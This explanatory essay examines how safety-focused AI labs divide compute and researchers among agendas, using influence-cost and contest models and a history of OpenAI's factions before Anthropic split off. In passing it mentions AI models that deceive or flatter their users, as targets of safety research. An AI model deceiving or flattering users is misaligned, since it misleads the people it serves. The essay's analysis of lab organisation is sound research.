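# How safety-focused AI labs divide compute and staff among research agendas, and whether a shared safety mission reduces internal friction

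## What the labs have to divide, and what counts as friction

A frontier AI lab is a company that builds, or tries to build, the most capable AI models of its day. Four of these labs have stated a safety purpose from early on and are commonly called safety-focused labs. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, and its 2018 charter committed it to ensuring that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, a company that must by law balance a stated public purpose against its stockholders' profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, gives that purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Safe Superintelligence,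 which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, announced a safe superintelligence as its only goal and product. Google DeepMind fits the label least well. DeepMind's founders reportedly made an ethics board a condition of their sale to Google in 2014, but the lab is now part of a company whose revenue comes mainly from advertising and cloud services.

People disagree about whether any of the four labs deserves to be called safety-focused. One reason is that the industry's financial incentives reward speed, as Mills reported in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (2026). Another is that critics such as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), think even Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety when it talks to investors.

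### Three claims on the same chips

All four labs need compute, the chip time used to train, test and run AI models. You can measure it in chip-hours or money. The labs must divide it among three kinds of work.

Capability research aims to improve what models can do. The final training run that produces a new model uses less than half of the research compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, compared OpenAI with two smaller developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, and found that final training runs took a small share of research and development spending on compute at all three. Much of the rest pays for experiments. A lab at the frontier has many plausible directions and nobody ahead to copy, so it has to find out for itself which ideas still work at scale. Much of the competition inside a lab is therefore between experiments that belong to different research agendas, each a line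 of work based on a particular theory of what matters.

Safety research is work meant to make models controllable, honest or hard to misuse. Like capability research, it needs chips to run large models, for example to test whether one deceives its users. The boundary between the two is contested. A training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, so the chip-hours spent on it could reasonably be counted as either safety or capability research.

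The remaining claim on compute is inference, which means running trained models for customers. Inference brings in the revenue that pays for everything else, but it is not necessarily the largest claim. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Most of that went to research and development, and *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports an estimate that less than a third went to serving customers. The single figure for research and development does not show how much went to safety.

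Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, divides compute a little differently. In a May 2026 podcast interview, transcribed by Sozai as *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, he separated model development, serving customers, and employees' own use of Anthropic's models. He said the chips its employees use could bring in billions of dollars of revenue if the company cut off their access.

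### Why nobody can simply buy more

Labs have to order chips long before they know what they will need. Rao said that a lab that buys too much goes out of business, while one that buys too little can neither serve its customers nor stay at the frontier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has signalled that he would rather temporarily lose some customers than overbuy, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). When Anthropic capped its customers' use at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own usage limits.

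Compute cost Anthropic $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion, Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. She put the company's commitments for future compute and infrastructure at $542 billion to $567 billion, while Mowshowitz counted roughly $800 billion in compute commitments. Anthropic depends on Amazon, Google and Microsoft for computing capacity, although all three are building rival products, and it warned investors that they might put their own needs first.

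The pool is growing fast. Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. Such growth may not settle quarrels over resources, because a team with a larger budget can still end up running fewer experiments. Suppose a lab's budget quadruples in a year while one team's share falls from 10% to 5%. The team has twice as much to spend, but if a convincing experiment now has to run on models that cost four times as much, it can afford half as many experiments and will feel poorer. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, pointed to this pressure when he said that researchers "need a lot of chips" to try new ideas "at a big enough scale", as quoted in The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity*.

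Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* points out that when a cloud company serves a lab's model to its own customers, the lab may lack the control to move those chips to research. Anthropic has spent years making the chips it does control interchangeable, so that the same hardware can train a model, serve customers or help employees. This is efficient, but it also means that almost any team's allocation can, in principle, go to somebody else at short notice.

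Teams that lose out usually face delays. Andrew Dai, a former Google researcher, described one case in *Google's own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in The Star. He said a large training run in 2024 led Google to pause some research projects for about a quarter, and some people abandoned their work as a result.

Senior researchers are scarce too, and each shortage makes the other worse. *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer, who had left to start a company. Less than two years later he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and shortly afterwards he went to OpenAI. Anna Goldie, another Google DeepMind researcher, told Bloomberg that the company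 offered her more compute to stay, but she left anyway. A lab that offers one researcher more chips to stay has to take them from someone else's experiments.

### Ways to allocate

The most common method is for executives to rank the projects. OpenAI did this in December 2025, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT and delayed work on advertising, a personal assistant, and agents for health and shopping, according to Clark's *Google Has OpenAI Rattled. Why That's a Problem for Oracle and Microsoft* (2025). Ranking is quick and lets a lab concentrate its resources on one project, but it also gives every team a reason to lobby those executives. At Google, co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes steps in to move compute to projects he thinks are important, according to Wallstreetcn's *硅谷AI现状* ("The state of AI in Silicon Valley"), a Chinese article that draws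 on foreign press reports.

At Anthropic, according to Rao, each team explains what it would do with the compute, and the group compares the likely returns. He called the process collaborative and said there were no fights. But he was the finance chief of a company that filed for a stock market listing five months later, so his account is weak evidence of how teams feel when they get less compute than they wanted. Comparing returns may also suit some work better than other work, because the extra revenue from a faster model is easier to estimate than the value of preventing a disaster.

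A lab can instead give teams or individuals a fixed budget and let them spend it as they like. Google Brain, the research group that Google merged with DeepMind in 2023, went furthest with this. Each of its researchers received credits to spend on chips in an internal market, where prices rose and fell with demand, and nobody had to persuade a vice-president. Some pooled their credits, or used those of teammates who were asleep or on holiday, to run something bigger than one person's credits would cover. This worked well when a meaningful project needed few chips, but it works badly for a single enormous training run, because no one's credits come close to covering it. Google still keeps a pool for individual researchers, but Dai said that supply tightens whenever the company is training a large model.

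Under a reserved share, someone sets a minimum for one kind of work and everyone else argues about the remainder. Rao described "a level of compute for model development that we will not go below", even when that makes it harder to serve customers. Such a minimum protects only the work it covers, so one for model development keeps customer demand from crowding out research but doesn't by itself keep capability research from crowding out safety research. OpenAI's 2023 promise of compute for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, was an attempt to set a minimum for safety research.

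Finally, a lab can move people without changing budgets, often without ordering anyone to move. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023, said there was a "carrot of compute and promo" for researchers who joined the big language-model effort, while those who stayed out would have no chips. He said some researchers work on language models because the company has made those models the priority, even when they are more interested in something else.

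### Separate safety teams and embedded ones

How a lab organises its safety staff affects what people fight over. A separate safety team has its own leader, headcount and usually its own request for compute. It can study questions that no product needs answered this year, and its leader can object to a release without first overruling the people building the product, who might set the leader's bonus under another arrangement. But the team has to compete openly with everyone else for compute, and may then struggle to get its findings used in the models.

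The alternative is to place safety work inside the teams that build models. A researcher who redesigns the training signal so that a model stops flattering its users is doing safety research, but the work uses the chips already assigned to the ordinary training run, so there is no separate request that could be refused. The results also go into the model immediately. However, the researcher has to meet the model's deadline and answers to a manager whom the lab probably judges on whether the model ships.

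When a lab dissolves a separate safety team and moves its members to other teams, the safety share, meaning the part of a stated total of compute that goes to safety research, may fall on paper even though the work continues. The work may also quietly stop while the lab calls the change integration. An organisation chart doesn't show which has happened, because the answer depends on what the same people worked on six months later and how many chips they had.

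### What friction looks like

Coordination cost is the time and money spent getting people to act together, plus the work missed as a result. Every lab has some. Rao estimated that he spends 30% to 40% of his time on compute, even though he says his company has no fights about it. Much of that time goes to buying chips as well as dividing them. Internal friction is narrower and covers only visible coordination failures: lobbying for resources, blocked requests, stalled decisions, open dissent, departures and splits.

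The claim that a shared safety mission reduces friction is really several claims, and they could come apart.

One is that people with a common mission lobby less. Economists use the term "influence activity" for effort that goes into persuading the people who allocate resources, at the expense of the work itself. It is hard to measure because some persuasion is useful. An executive who must choose between two experiments needs somebody to explain them. Influence activity is more worrying when it changes which research people choose to do, which can happen without any open dispute. Dai said that Google researchers who want more compute often turn to short-term questions whose answers might go into the next version of Gemini, Google's main AI model, because leaders can more easily see the value of that work.

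A shared mission might also speed up decisions, which one could test by measuring how long requests wait and how many people must approve them. Goldie said that at her own start-up she no longer has to ask "like 10 layers above me for permission". Her remark suggests that size and hierarchy cause delay, so a small lab without a mission might decide just as fast. Any comparison between a young safety-focused lab and an old conglomerate therefore has trouble separating the effect of mission from the effects of size and hierarchy.

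A mission might also keep people from leaving, or it might make them more likely to leave. Someone who joined to prevent a catastrophe may find it harder to put up with a strategy they think mistaken than someone who joined for the salary. Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Mills interviewed, left OpenAI in 2024 over concerns about safety.

The last possibility is that disagreement stays just as common but does less harm, because the losing side trusts the winners' motives and keeps working. People who share a goal can still disagree about how to reach it, so a shared mission doesn't guarantee agreement on research. Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on Gemini, believed that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, was the next frontier, and thought Google was giving too little compute to the stage of training where it matters. He left with a colleague to start a company.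 If this possibility holds, researchers at a safety-focused lab who lose such an argument would more often put their objections in writing and stay, instead of leaving to start a rival company.

### Silence, departures and the press

A lab with no visible quarrels may have few disagreements, or its staff may be afraid to voice them. The executives who hear complaints also allocate compute and promotions, and employees who own shares in a company preparing to go public have a financial reason not to air their doubts publicly. The lab may also have hired only people who already agreed with its strategy, in which case those who disagree never applied.

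These explanations predict different things. If staff really agree, they should say much the same in private, or after they leave, as they do in public. If they are afraid to speak, their public and private views should differ. With selective hiring, the gap would be small, and friction would come later, when the lab changes the strategy that people had signed up for. There is some evidence of a gap. Since leaving OpenAI, Kokotajlo has given talks to current employees at AI companies, and he described a "continuous process of conflicted feelings and internal discussion" about whether they should stop. He is a critic who thinks that nobody can scale AI safely, and staff with doubts are probably more likely to attend his talks. Still, an outsider counting resignations and open letters would have missed those conversations.

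Departures are easier to count but nearly as hard to interpret. Most of the former Google researchers in the Bloomberg report had gone on to found start-ups, and founders who are hiring and raising money benefit from the idea that the big labs deny good research the resources it needs. Researchers who asked for chips, got them and stayed are mostly missing from the story. People also leave for several reasons, and retelling tends to reduce these to one. Clark and colleagues open their article by reporting that Google cut the compute of one of Shazeer's teams and that he left soon afterwards. In Wallstreetcn's version, he left because he was short of compute. That may be true, but the order of events alone does not establish it.

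Reporters also hear about refused requests far more often than granted ones, because granted requests make no news. Official accounts, in contrast, understate friction. Google, for example, told Bloomberg that its allocation was a "rigorous, ongoing process". The most useful evidence is therefore documents produced for another purpose, such as internal emails, court exhibits and budgets, and accounts in which people admit something that does not help their case.

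## What economic models predict about shared goals and internal lobbying

Economists have modelled fights over budgets inside companies since the 1980s, and in the best-known account these fights break out even when the boss is honest and clever. Milgrom and Roberts first modelled this argument in 1988 and restated it in *Bargaining costs, influence costs, and the organization of economic activity* (1990). They define influence costs as the losses that arise when members of an organisation try to sway its decisions for their private benefit, and when the organisation tries to stop them. These costs come with central authority itself, because nobody lobbies a boss who has no power to change anything.

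Managers cannot credibly promise to ignore lobbying, even though doing so would discourage it. They might like to promise promotion to the most productive worker, because the promise makes everyone work harder. But once the vacancy comes up, they would rather promote whoever looks best qualified. Workers foresee this and spend time making themselves look qualified. The same problem can arise when a lab allocates compute. Suppose a research director announces that last year's results will decide this year's compute, but in March a team presents early evidence that its new method works. A good director would want to break the rule because the evidence is real. Teams know this in advance, so they all spend February preparing a case.

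The people who know most about a project are usually the ones who gain if it goes ahead, so they may distort or withhold what they know. Milgrom and Roberts give the example of the US Congress, which relies on the armed forces for information about what the armed forces need. The armed forces could make the same spending request out of rivalry between services, personal ambition or real concern for national security, and Congress has no way to separate these motives. An executive reading a safety team's request for compute is in a similar position, because the team could write the same memo out of fear of a catastrophe or a wish to publish a good paper.

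Organisations can defend themselves against internal lobbying, but the defences have drawbacks. Some universities make each school live on its own income, so a school gains little by complaining that another is better funded, but this also prevents worthwhile transfers between schools. Removing the boss and letting the parties bargain may not improve matters. Milgrom and Roberts consider two people who each demand part of a dollar and get nothing if their demands add up to more than a dollar. They will probably settle on half each if that split is obvious to both. Without an obvious split, as in most real bargains, anything from none of the dollar to all of it can be wasted. A simple rule about shares is attractive because it supplies an obvious split.

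Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, advised limiting decision makers' discretion, especially where a decision matters a great deal to the people affected and little to the organisation. At a lab, the choice between two equally promising experiments fits that description, and a queue could settle it. The split between capability and safety research doesn't, because the lab's stated purpose depends on getting that split right. A rigid rule for the split would do a lot of harm if it turned out to be wrong, but it may still be worth having if the staff do not trust the person who would otherwise decide.

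A promise of independence offers little protection if the person who made it can withdraw it. Tenneco, then the largest conglomerate in America, bought Houston Oil and Minerals in 1980 and decided to run it as an independent subsidiary. Within a year, Tenneco had lost 34% of Houston's managers, 25% of its exploration staff and 19% of its production staff. Houston had paid large bonuses, but a Tenneco executive insisted on the same standard of pay for everyone. Milgrom and Roberts think the most likely explanation is that Tenneco's executives interfered too much, perhaps because other divisions envied Houston's pay. This is weak evidence because it is only one case, and people often leave after takeovers anyway.

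They expected influence costs in governments and non-profits as well as in companies. But their definition refers to private benefit, so if a mission could make people stop caring about that, it might seem to remove the cause of the lobbying.

### Common values in place of supervision

The classic argument for expecting a shared mission to help comes from Ouchi's *Markets, Bureaucracies, and Clans* (1980). Ouchi argued that what it costs to satisfy people who work together that each is getting a fair deal depends on how hard it is to measure one person's contribution and how far their goals diverge. A market can handle clashing goals as long as contributions are easy to measure. A shopper buying a candy bar, for example, need not care what the shopkeeper wants. A bureaucracy uses supervisors and rules, and can handle goals that diverge moderately and contributions that are moderately hard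 to measure. When people's work is so entangled that any standard for judging one person would be arbitrary, supervision fails. The remaining option is what Ouchi called a clan, a group whose members want the same things and so don't need watching. He pointed to Japanese companies that hired inexperienced workers, taught them to accept the company's goals as their own, and paid them by length of service and number of dependents.

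Safety research is among the hardest kinds of work to measure. If a model never deceives its users, nobody can easily tell which researcher prevented it, or whether the model would have deceived them without that work. Ouchi's argument implies that common values should be most useful in safety research. Close colleagues can often tell who is doing good work, even when they can't prove it to an outsider.

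A clan, however, cannot carry out the close audits that would catch a cheating member, so opportunism does more damage there than in a bureaucracy. Researchers might accept vague assurances about compute because they trust their chief executive's motives. If they begin to suspect that the executive is using the mission as cover, further appeals to it won't reassure them, and they will want written commitments and someone to check that they are kept.

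Clans also take years to build, and Ouchi cited the earlier theorist Elton Mayo's view that unstable employment is the main threat to them. Ouchi warned that in organisations using new technologies, rapid change, unstable employment or the difficulty of judging performance might overwhelm every method of control. This description fits a frontier lab whose researchers move back and forth between rivals.

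Ouchi listed "common values and beliefs" as one requirement of a clan. People can share values without sharing beliefs, and this distinction is important for AI labs.

### Shared goals and shared beliefs

People who share a goal can still hold different beliefs about which actions would achieve it. Two researchers might both want, above all, to keep advanced AI under human control. One thinks their lab must build the most capable models to study the dangers and influence the industry, while the other thinks every such model brings a disaster closer. Reminding them of the mission will not settle their argument, because each already bases their position on it.

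Economists have modelled corporate culture both as values and as beliefs. Besley and Persson, in *Joint Dynamics of Organizational Culture, Design and Performance*, treat culture as values that people have internalised, and note that a common approach in economics deals with beliefs and ignores the values underneath. Eric Van den Steen's *Culture Clash* (2010) defines culture as shared beliefs and values, but states its main results in terms of shared beliefs. In his model, shared beliefs lead to more delegation, less monitoring, more effort, greater satisfaction, faster coordination, more communication and less influence activity.

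A manager who expects her deputy to make the same choices she would has little reason to check up on him. The deputy works harder because he thinks the project will succeed. Neither gains much from trying to persuade the other. Agreement is especially useful when something happens that no contract covers, and *Set in Stone*, a 2026 paper on the origins of corporate culture, gives the COVID-19 pandemic as an example.

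Van den Steen also found that shared beliefs have a drawback, because people who agree experiment less and collect less information. Someone who disagrees with her boss has a good reason to run an experiment, because she expects the result to prove her right. If everybody agrees, nobody expects the result to change the plan, so the experiment looks like a waste of compute. This could hurt a safety-focused lab more than frequent quarrels would, because staff who all believed the same mistaken theory of how to control AI would work together smoothly but be slow to find the mistake.

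When two companies merge, and each is united internally but different from the other, the combined company has less internal agreement than either had before. The model then predicts more monitoring and lobbying, but also more experiments. Google's merger of Brain with DeepMind looks like a natural test, although it also changed the organisation's size and leadership.

Staff who appear to agree may not share the same beliefs. Li and Van den Steen (2019), in *Birds of a Feather . . . Enforce Social Norms?*, analyse how shared beliefs give rise to social norms, and why people may go on to enforce norms that contradict their own beliefs. They find such norms more likely in attractive organisations, and a well-paid job at a famous lab is attractive. Colleagues as well as executives may therefore discourage dissent. A lab where agreement is only outward would get few of the benefits in Van den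 Steen's model, because a manager cannot safely delegate to a deputy who only acts convinced.

### An illustration with two teams

An example with invented numbers shows how much difference beliefs can make. It uses a standard model of contests that the economist Gordon Tullock published in 1980.

Two teams want the same block of compute, which is worth V to whichever team gets it. Team 1 spends x on lobbying and team 2 spends y, in the same units as V. Each team's chance of winning equals its share of the total lobbying, so team 1 wins with probability x/(x + y).

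Start with selfish teams. Team 1 chooses x to maximise

V · x/(x + y) − x.

A little more effort raises a team's chance of winning at the rate y/(x + y)², so the team keeps lobbying until V · y/(x + y)² = 1. The teams are alike, so x = y, and the condition becomes V/(4x) = 1, which gives x = V/4. Together the teams put in effort worth half the value of the prize, yet each has the same 50% chance as if neither had lobbied. Neither can safely stop lobbying alone, because the other could then win the whole prize with very little effort.

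Now suppose each team gives weight a to the other's success, where a lies between 0 and 1. Losing is no longer worth nothing to team 1. It is worth aV, so team 1 maximises

V · x/(x + y) + aV · y/(x + y) − x = aV + (1 − a)V · x/(x + y) − x.

The first term on the right, aV, doesn't depend on x. The team therefore acts like a selfish team competing for a smaller prize, (1 − a)V, and spends (1 − a)V/4. *Altruism and Spite in Tullock Contest* (Milchtaich and Zahojay, 2023) shows that contestants in such contests can only gain from mutual altruism. In some other interactions between two parties, altruism leaves both worse off.

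In the final case, both teams want only the common goal, and neither cares who gets the credit. But each believes that the other's agenda would do only a fraction b as much good as its own, so a team that loses expects the compute to produce bV instead of V. The algebra is the same as before with b in place of a, so each team spends (1 − b)V/4. With b = 0.2, each spends 0.2V, which is only a fifth less than the V/4 that completely selfish teams would spend.

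| The two teams | Lobbying by each team |
|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.25V |
| Each gives the other's success half the weight of its own (a = 0.5) | 0.125V |
| Same goal, and each thinks the other's agenda nearly as good (b = 0.9) | 0.025V |
| Same goal, and each thinks the other's agenda far worse (b = 0.2) | 0.2V |
| Same goal, and each thinks the other's agenda harmful (b = −0.5) | 0.375V |

A shared goal does not by itself end the contest. Lobbying falls to zero only when b = 1, meaning each team thinks the compute would do just as much good if the other team had it. The bottom row matters most for AI. A safety researcher may think that a larger training run does harm, while the people planning the run may think that delay would let a less careful rival take the lead. Each side then has a reason to lobby 50% harder than a selfish team, which doesn't care what the other team does with the compute.

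A mission can also raise V by making the prize seem more valuable. Staff will accept losing more easily if they think they are competing for a faster chatbot than if they think the survival of humanity is at stake. With b = 0.2, a 25% increase in V cancels the mission's calming effect. But the mission might also make people value the research hours they give up to lobby. If the prize and the hours rise in value together, the time spent on lobbying stays the same. Lobbying increases when people think a particular allocation decision matters much more than their ordinary work.

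The outcome also changes if one team is more open-minded than the other. Suppose team 1 thinks team 2's agenda is worth 80% of its own, while team 2 thinks team 1's is worth only 20%. Team 1 then competes as if for a prize of 0.2V, and team 2 as if for 0.8V. In this model each team's chance of winning is proportional to its effective prize, so the open-minded team wins one time in five. Total lobbying is 0.16V, compared with 0.4V if both teams valued the other's agenda at 20%. The lab would therefore look fairly harmonious to an outsider, even though the more dogmatic team usually got the compute.

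### What the illustration leaves out

This model treats the allocator as a lottery, but a real allocator knows something about the research. If the allocator decided on the merits 80% of the time and lobbying settled only the remaining cases, selfish teams would spend 0.05V each, a quarter of what the unselfish but divided teams spent under the lottery. A well-informed allocator can therefore reduce lobbying more than a shared goal does, and competent managers may be the reason a lab has little internal lobbying.

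The model also counts all lobbying as waste, although some persuasion is useful. Van den Steen's result about information suggests that a lab would lose some of that useful persuasion if its staff agreed on everything. But a well-meaning researcher who is sure that her agenda will prevent a catastrophe may feel justified in exaggerating her results.

Compute is easy to divide, which the winner-take-all version doesn't account for. *Rent seeking incentives in share contests* (2018) contrasts contests for the whole prize with contests in which effort determines each side's share. If a team's benefit is proportional to the number of chips it gets, the calculations above stay the same. But returns may diminish. If an agenda's value rises with the square root of its compute, a team that thinks the other agenda is half as valuable as its own (b = 0.5) would voluntarily leave it 20% of the chips.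 With b = 0.2 it would leave about 4%, and a selfish team would leave nothing.

Total spending on lobbying increases with the number of teams. Ten identical selfish teams each spend only 0.09V, but the total rises from half the prize to 90% of it. The same discount for shared beliefs applies, so ten unselfish teams with b = 0.2 would together spend 0.72V. Total lobbying could therefore grow as a lab adds teams, even if nobody became more selfish or stubborn.

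### Predictions for the labs

If these models are roughly right, people at safety-focused labs will still fight over resources, but mostly because they disagree about which research will work. Friction should rise sharply when a new result or a change of strategy splits opinion, even if the mission statement stays the same. If the fights instead track bonuses, titles and credit for papers, ordinary self-interest is the better explanation. Field studies of value conflict can examine how often strong values lead to conflict in practice.

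Self-interest and honest disagreement are hard to tell apart from the amount of lobbying alone, since a and b enter the formula in the same way. Responses to evidence are more revealing. A team that honestly believes in its agenda should ask for less compute after its experiments fail, while a team protecting its budget will look for a new justification. Voluntary concessions are also informative. Leaders of capability research who share the safety goal and see some value in the safety agenda should give up some chips without pressure, even when chips are short.

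Friction should also rise as staff come to think powerful AI is near, because each decision then seems to matter more. This will be hard to test because budgets, headcount and commercial pressure have been rising over the same years.

These models predict that a lab whose founders share one theory of safety will make decisions quickly, require few approvals, and be slow to fund experiments that might prove the theory wrong. Lobbying should increase as the lab hires people with other views. If the lab grows large and its staff plainly disagree, yet few requests stall and few people leave, either the mission has an effect not included in these models or the managers are unusually well informed.

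None of the models above includes the option for a team to leave. But researchers who think the other side's agenda is harmful can leave if someone else will pay for their compute. They would be most likely to leave in groups that share a belief, and any organisation they start should at first have less internal conflict than the one they left.

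## OpenAI before 2021: factions under one mission, and the founding of Anthropic

By 2019 OpenAI's staff shared a charter but had split into groups with different priorities. The journalist Karen Hao, who wrote a book about the company, counts three. As the website Intelligibberish (2026) summarises her account, Exploratory Research wanted to extend what AI could do, Safety wanted to prevent catastrophes, and Startup wanted to sell products as fast as possible. Altman reportedly warned staff against becoming tribes.

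OpenAI was a good test of whether a written mission could prevent factions, because it had tried hard to make its charter matter. In 2020 The Next Web, drawing on Hao's MIT Technology Review profile of the lab, described the charter's standing among staff as almost religious and reported that OpenAI tied pay to how well people adhered to it.

The need for money strengthened the Startup group. OpenAI's leaders concluded that a non-profit could not raise enough for the research they wanted to do, so in 2019 they set up a capped-profit company under it, as Hao explains in Big Think's *The chaos inside OpenAI*. Many early members of the Safety group came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and treats rogue AI as one of the gravest threats to humanity.

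People in the Safety group started much of the work that later made money, so Intelligibberish goes too far when it calls the factions irreconcilable in this period. Hao (2025), in *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of *Empire of AI*, lists code generation, the study of how models improve with size, and training models on human feedback as examples. Many safety-minded staff came to feel that Altman had taken their work and turned it against its purpose.

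### The bid for ten thousand chips

The largest of these projects began when Alec Radford trained a model called GPT-1 to predict the next word in a text. Few people outside OpenAI noticed it, but the lab gave Radford more compute to continue. Dario Amodei, who then directed research at OpenAI, began working with him, and their teams built GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

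Amodei then asked to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 Nvidia chips at once in a supercomputer that Microsoft was about to deliver as part of its investment in OpenAI. At the time, researchers considered a few dozen chips a lot. According to Hao's book, many colleagues doubted that the plan would work, and some argued that growing the models gradually would be more scientific and predictable.

His teams had evidence for going big. In January 2020 the physicist Jared Kaplan, Amodei and several colleagues published what they called scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, its training data and the compute spent on it. For compute, they found roughly

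L ∝ C^(−0.05),

where C is the training compute and L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next word. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so the loss falls by 11%. A lab that split its chips equally between ten teams would therefore end up with ten models, each with a loss about 12% higher than that of the one large model it could have trained instead. Anyone who believed the formula and cared mainly about the best model had a reason to oppose equal shares.

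The other leaders backed Amodei on how to use the chips, but they had different reasons and did not agree on what the finished model was for. Sutskever wanted to test his hypothesis about scaling. Greg Brockman, a co-founder who later became OpenAI's president, wanted to raise the company's profile, and Altman wanted to take the biggest gamble available. Amodei wanted to extend OpenAI's lead over other developers.

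It is harder to say which teams lost compute as a result, because nobody has published OpenAI's allocations from those years. Robotics was the obvious rival. OpenAI had taught a robotic hand to solve a Rubik's Cube, but frequent hardware failures made progress slow and expensive. OpenAI later disbanded the robotics team, though this doesn't establish that the team's chips went to GPT-3. The sceptics clearly lost the argument, and a leading member of the Safety group had won the largest block of compute the lab had ever had.

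### Why safety researchers favoured larger models

Some people at OpenAI who feared powerful AI wanted to build it faster, partly because their research needed more capable models. In 2017, one of Amodei's teams began teaching AI systems from human preferences, starting with a simulated figure that learned to do backflips. Amodei wanted to apply the method to questions about human values, but that required a model that could hold a meaningful conversation, which GPT-1 couldn't do.

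He also argued that OpenAI should build the most capable model as quickly as it could but delay its release, using its lead to make the model safe before a less careful developer caught up. Others at OpenAI worried about a "hardware overhang". If researchers held back while chips kept improving, somebody might later use all that spare computing power at once, and AI would advance too abruptly for anyone to adapt.

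Geoffrey Irving, a research lead in OpenAI's Safety group, moved to DeepMind in October 2019 and soon circulated a memo he had brought with him, which argued for scaling language models.

Critics of the scaling argument say that a lead helps safety only if the leader keeps its methods quiet and controls the release, but OpenAI published its results and in June 2020 began selling access to GPT-3. DeepMind then put more resources into language models. Buying more chips also encourages manufacturers to make more, which weakens the hardware argument. Some of Amodei's circle also thought that another company would soon have scaled language models anyway. Hao disputes this, and events at Google give her view some support. Jeff Dean, then Google's head of research, proposed pooling compute for one giant model after GPT-3 appeared, but the company's leaders did not adopt the idea until ChatGPT frightened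 them more than two years later.

Amodei controlled only half of the strategy, because he could get the model built but others decided whether to sell it. This helps explain how a group could win a contest over compute and leave within a year.

### Quarrels over authority

The personal disputes began before GPT-3, according to a 2026 Wall Street Journal report by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, republished by To Vima and based on interviews with current and former employees of both companies and people close to the leaders. In 2017 Elon Musk, then OpenAI's main funder, asked Brockman and Sutskever to list what each employee had contributed. OpenAI then dismissed between 10% and 20% of its 60 staff, which Amodei thought needlessly cruel. Later Brockman raised the idea of selling artificial general intelligence to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Amodei thought this was close to treason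 and considered quitting.

After Musk left in early 2018, Altman promised Amodei that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, and Amodei agreed to stay on that condition. Amodei then learned that Altman had also told Brockman and Sutskever that they could fire him as chief executive if they thought he was doing a bad job. Amodei saw a contradiction, though Altman may not have, since the power to dismiss a chief executive isn't the same as running the lab day to day.

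The next fight was over whether Brockman could work on language models, which he wanted and Amodei opposed. Amodei's sister Daniela, who led the language project with Radford, offered to step down rather than accept Brockman on it, and Altman and Brockman eventually gave way. At a staff meeting Amodei mentioned that Radford did not want to work with Brockman, and Radford was mortified to have his preferences used in a fight between executives.

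Some quarrels were about credit. Amodei was angry when he learned that Altman and Brockman planned to meet Barack Obama without telling him, and he complained that Altman played down his contribution. When Altman promoted Amodei to vice-president of research in November 2019, he promised him as much publicity as Brockman and Sutskever received. Altman also told the board that Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in" when others wanted to pursue them. That is Altman's wording, but it suggests that Amodei's low opinion of other research agendas had become a management problem.

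A few months later, according to Hagey and Jin, Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. They denied it. He said another executive had told him, so Daniela called in that executive, who knew nothing about it. Altman then denied having said so, and the Amodeis began shouting at him. In March 2020 he asked the executives to review one another in writing. Brockman accused Daniela Amodei of creating bureaucratic processes to get her way, and she rebutted him point by point.

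Late that year, a group formed around Dario Amodei with a plan to start its own company. According to Hao's book, they hurried because the scaling laws implied that training a frontier model would cost more every year, so a new competitor had to start soon or not at all. Amodei and nearly a dozen others left around the end of 2020. Seven former OpenAI leaders founded Anthropic, and four of them had co-written the scaling-laws paper.

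### What each side said about the split

In public, both sides were friendly. OpenAI (2020) announced on 29 December that Amodei and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus "less on product development and more on research". The company quoted him telling staff that "we share the same goal of safe artificial general intelligence". It did not mention the shouting or the peer reviews. Both sides had reason to stay polite, because the founders were launching a company and OpenAI had to reassure its customers and staff.

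Amodei gave a fuller explanation in a July 2023 interview with Fortune. He said a group inside OpenAI had believed, more strongly than most of their colleagues, that models would keep improving with more compute and that scale alone would not give them good values. He has also attributed his departure to differences in vision and approach, and NDTV reports his view that it is better to follow your own vision. He was blunter in a 2026 message to Anthropic staff about OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon, in which he wrote of a pattern of behaviour he had often seen from Altman.

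To explain why safety researchers leave, Altman told The New Yorker in 2026 that his "vibes don't really fit" with much of traditional AI safety, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. He was talking about years of departures, so the remark is weak evidence about what happened in 2020.

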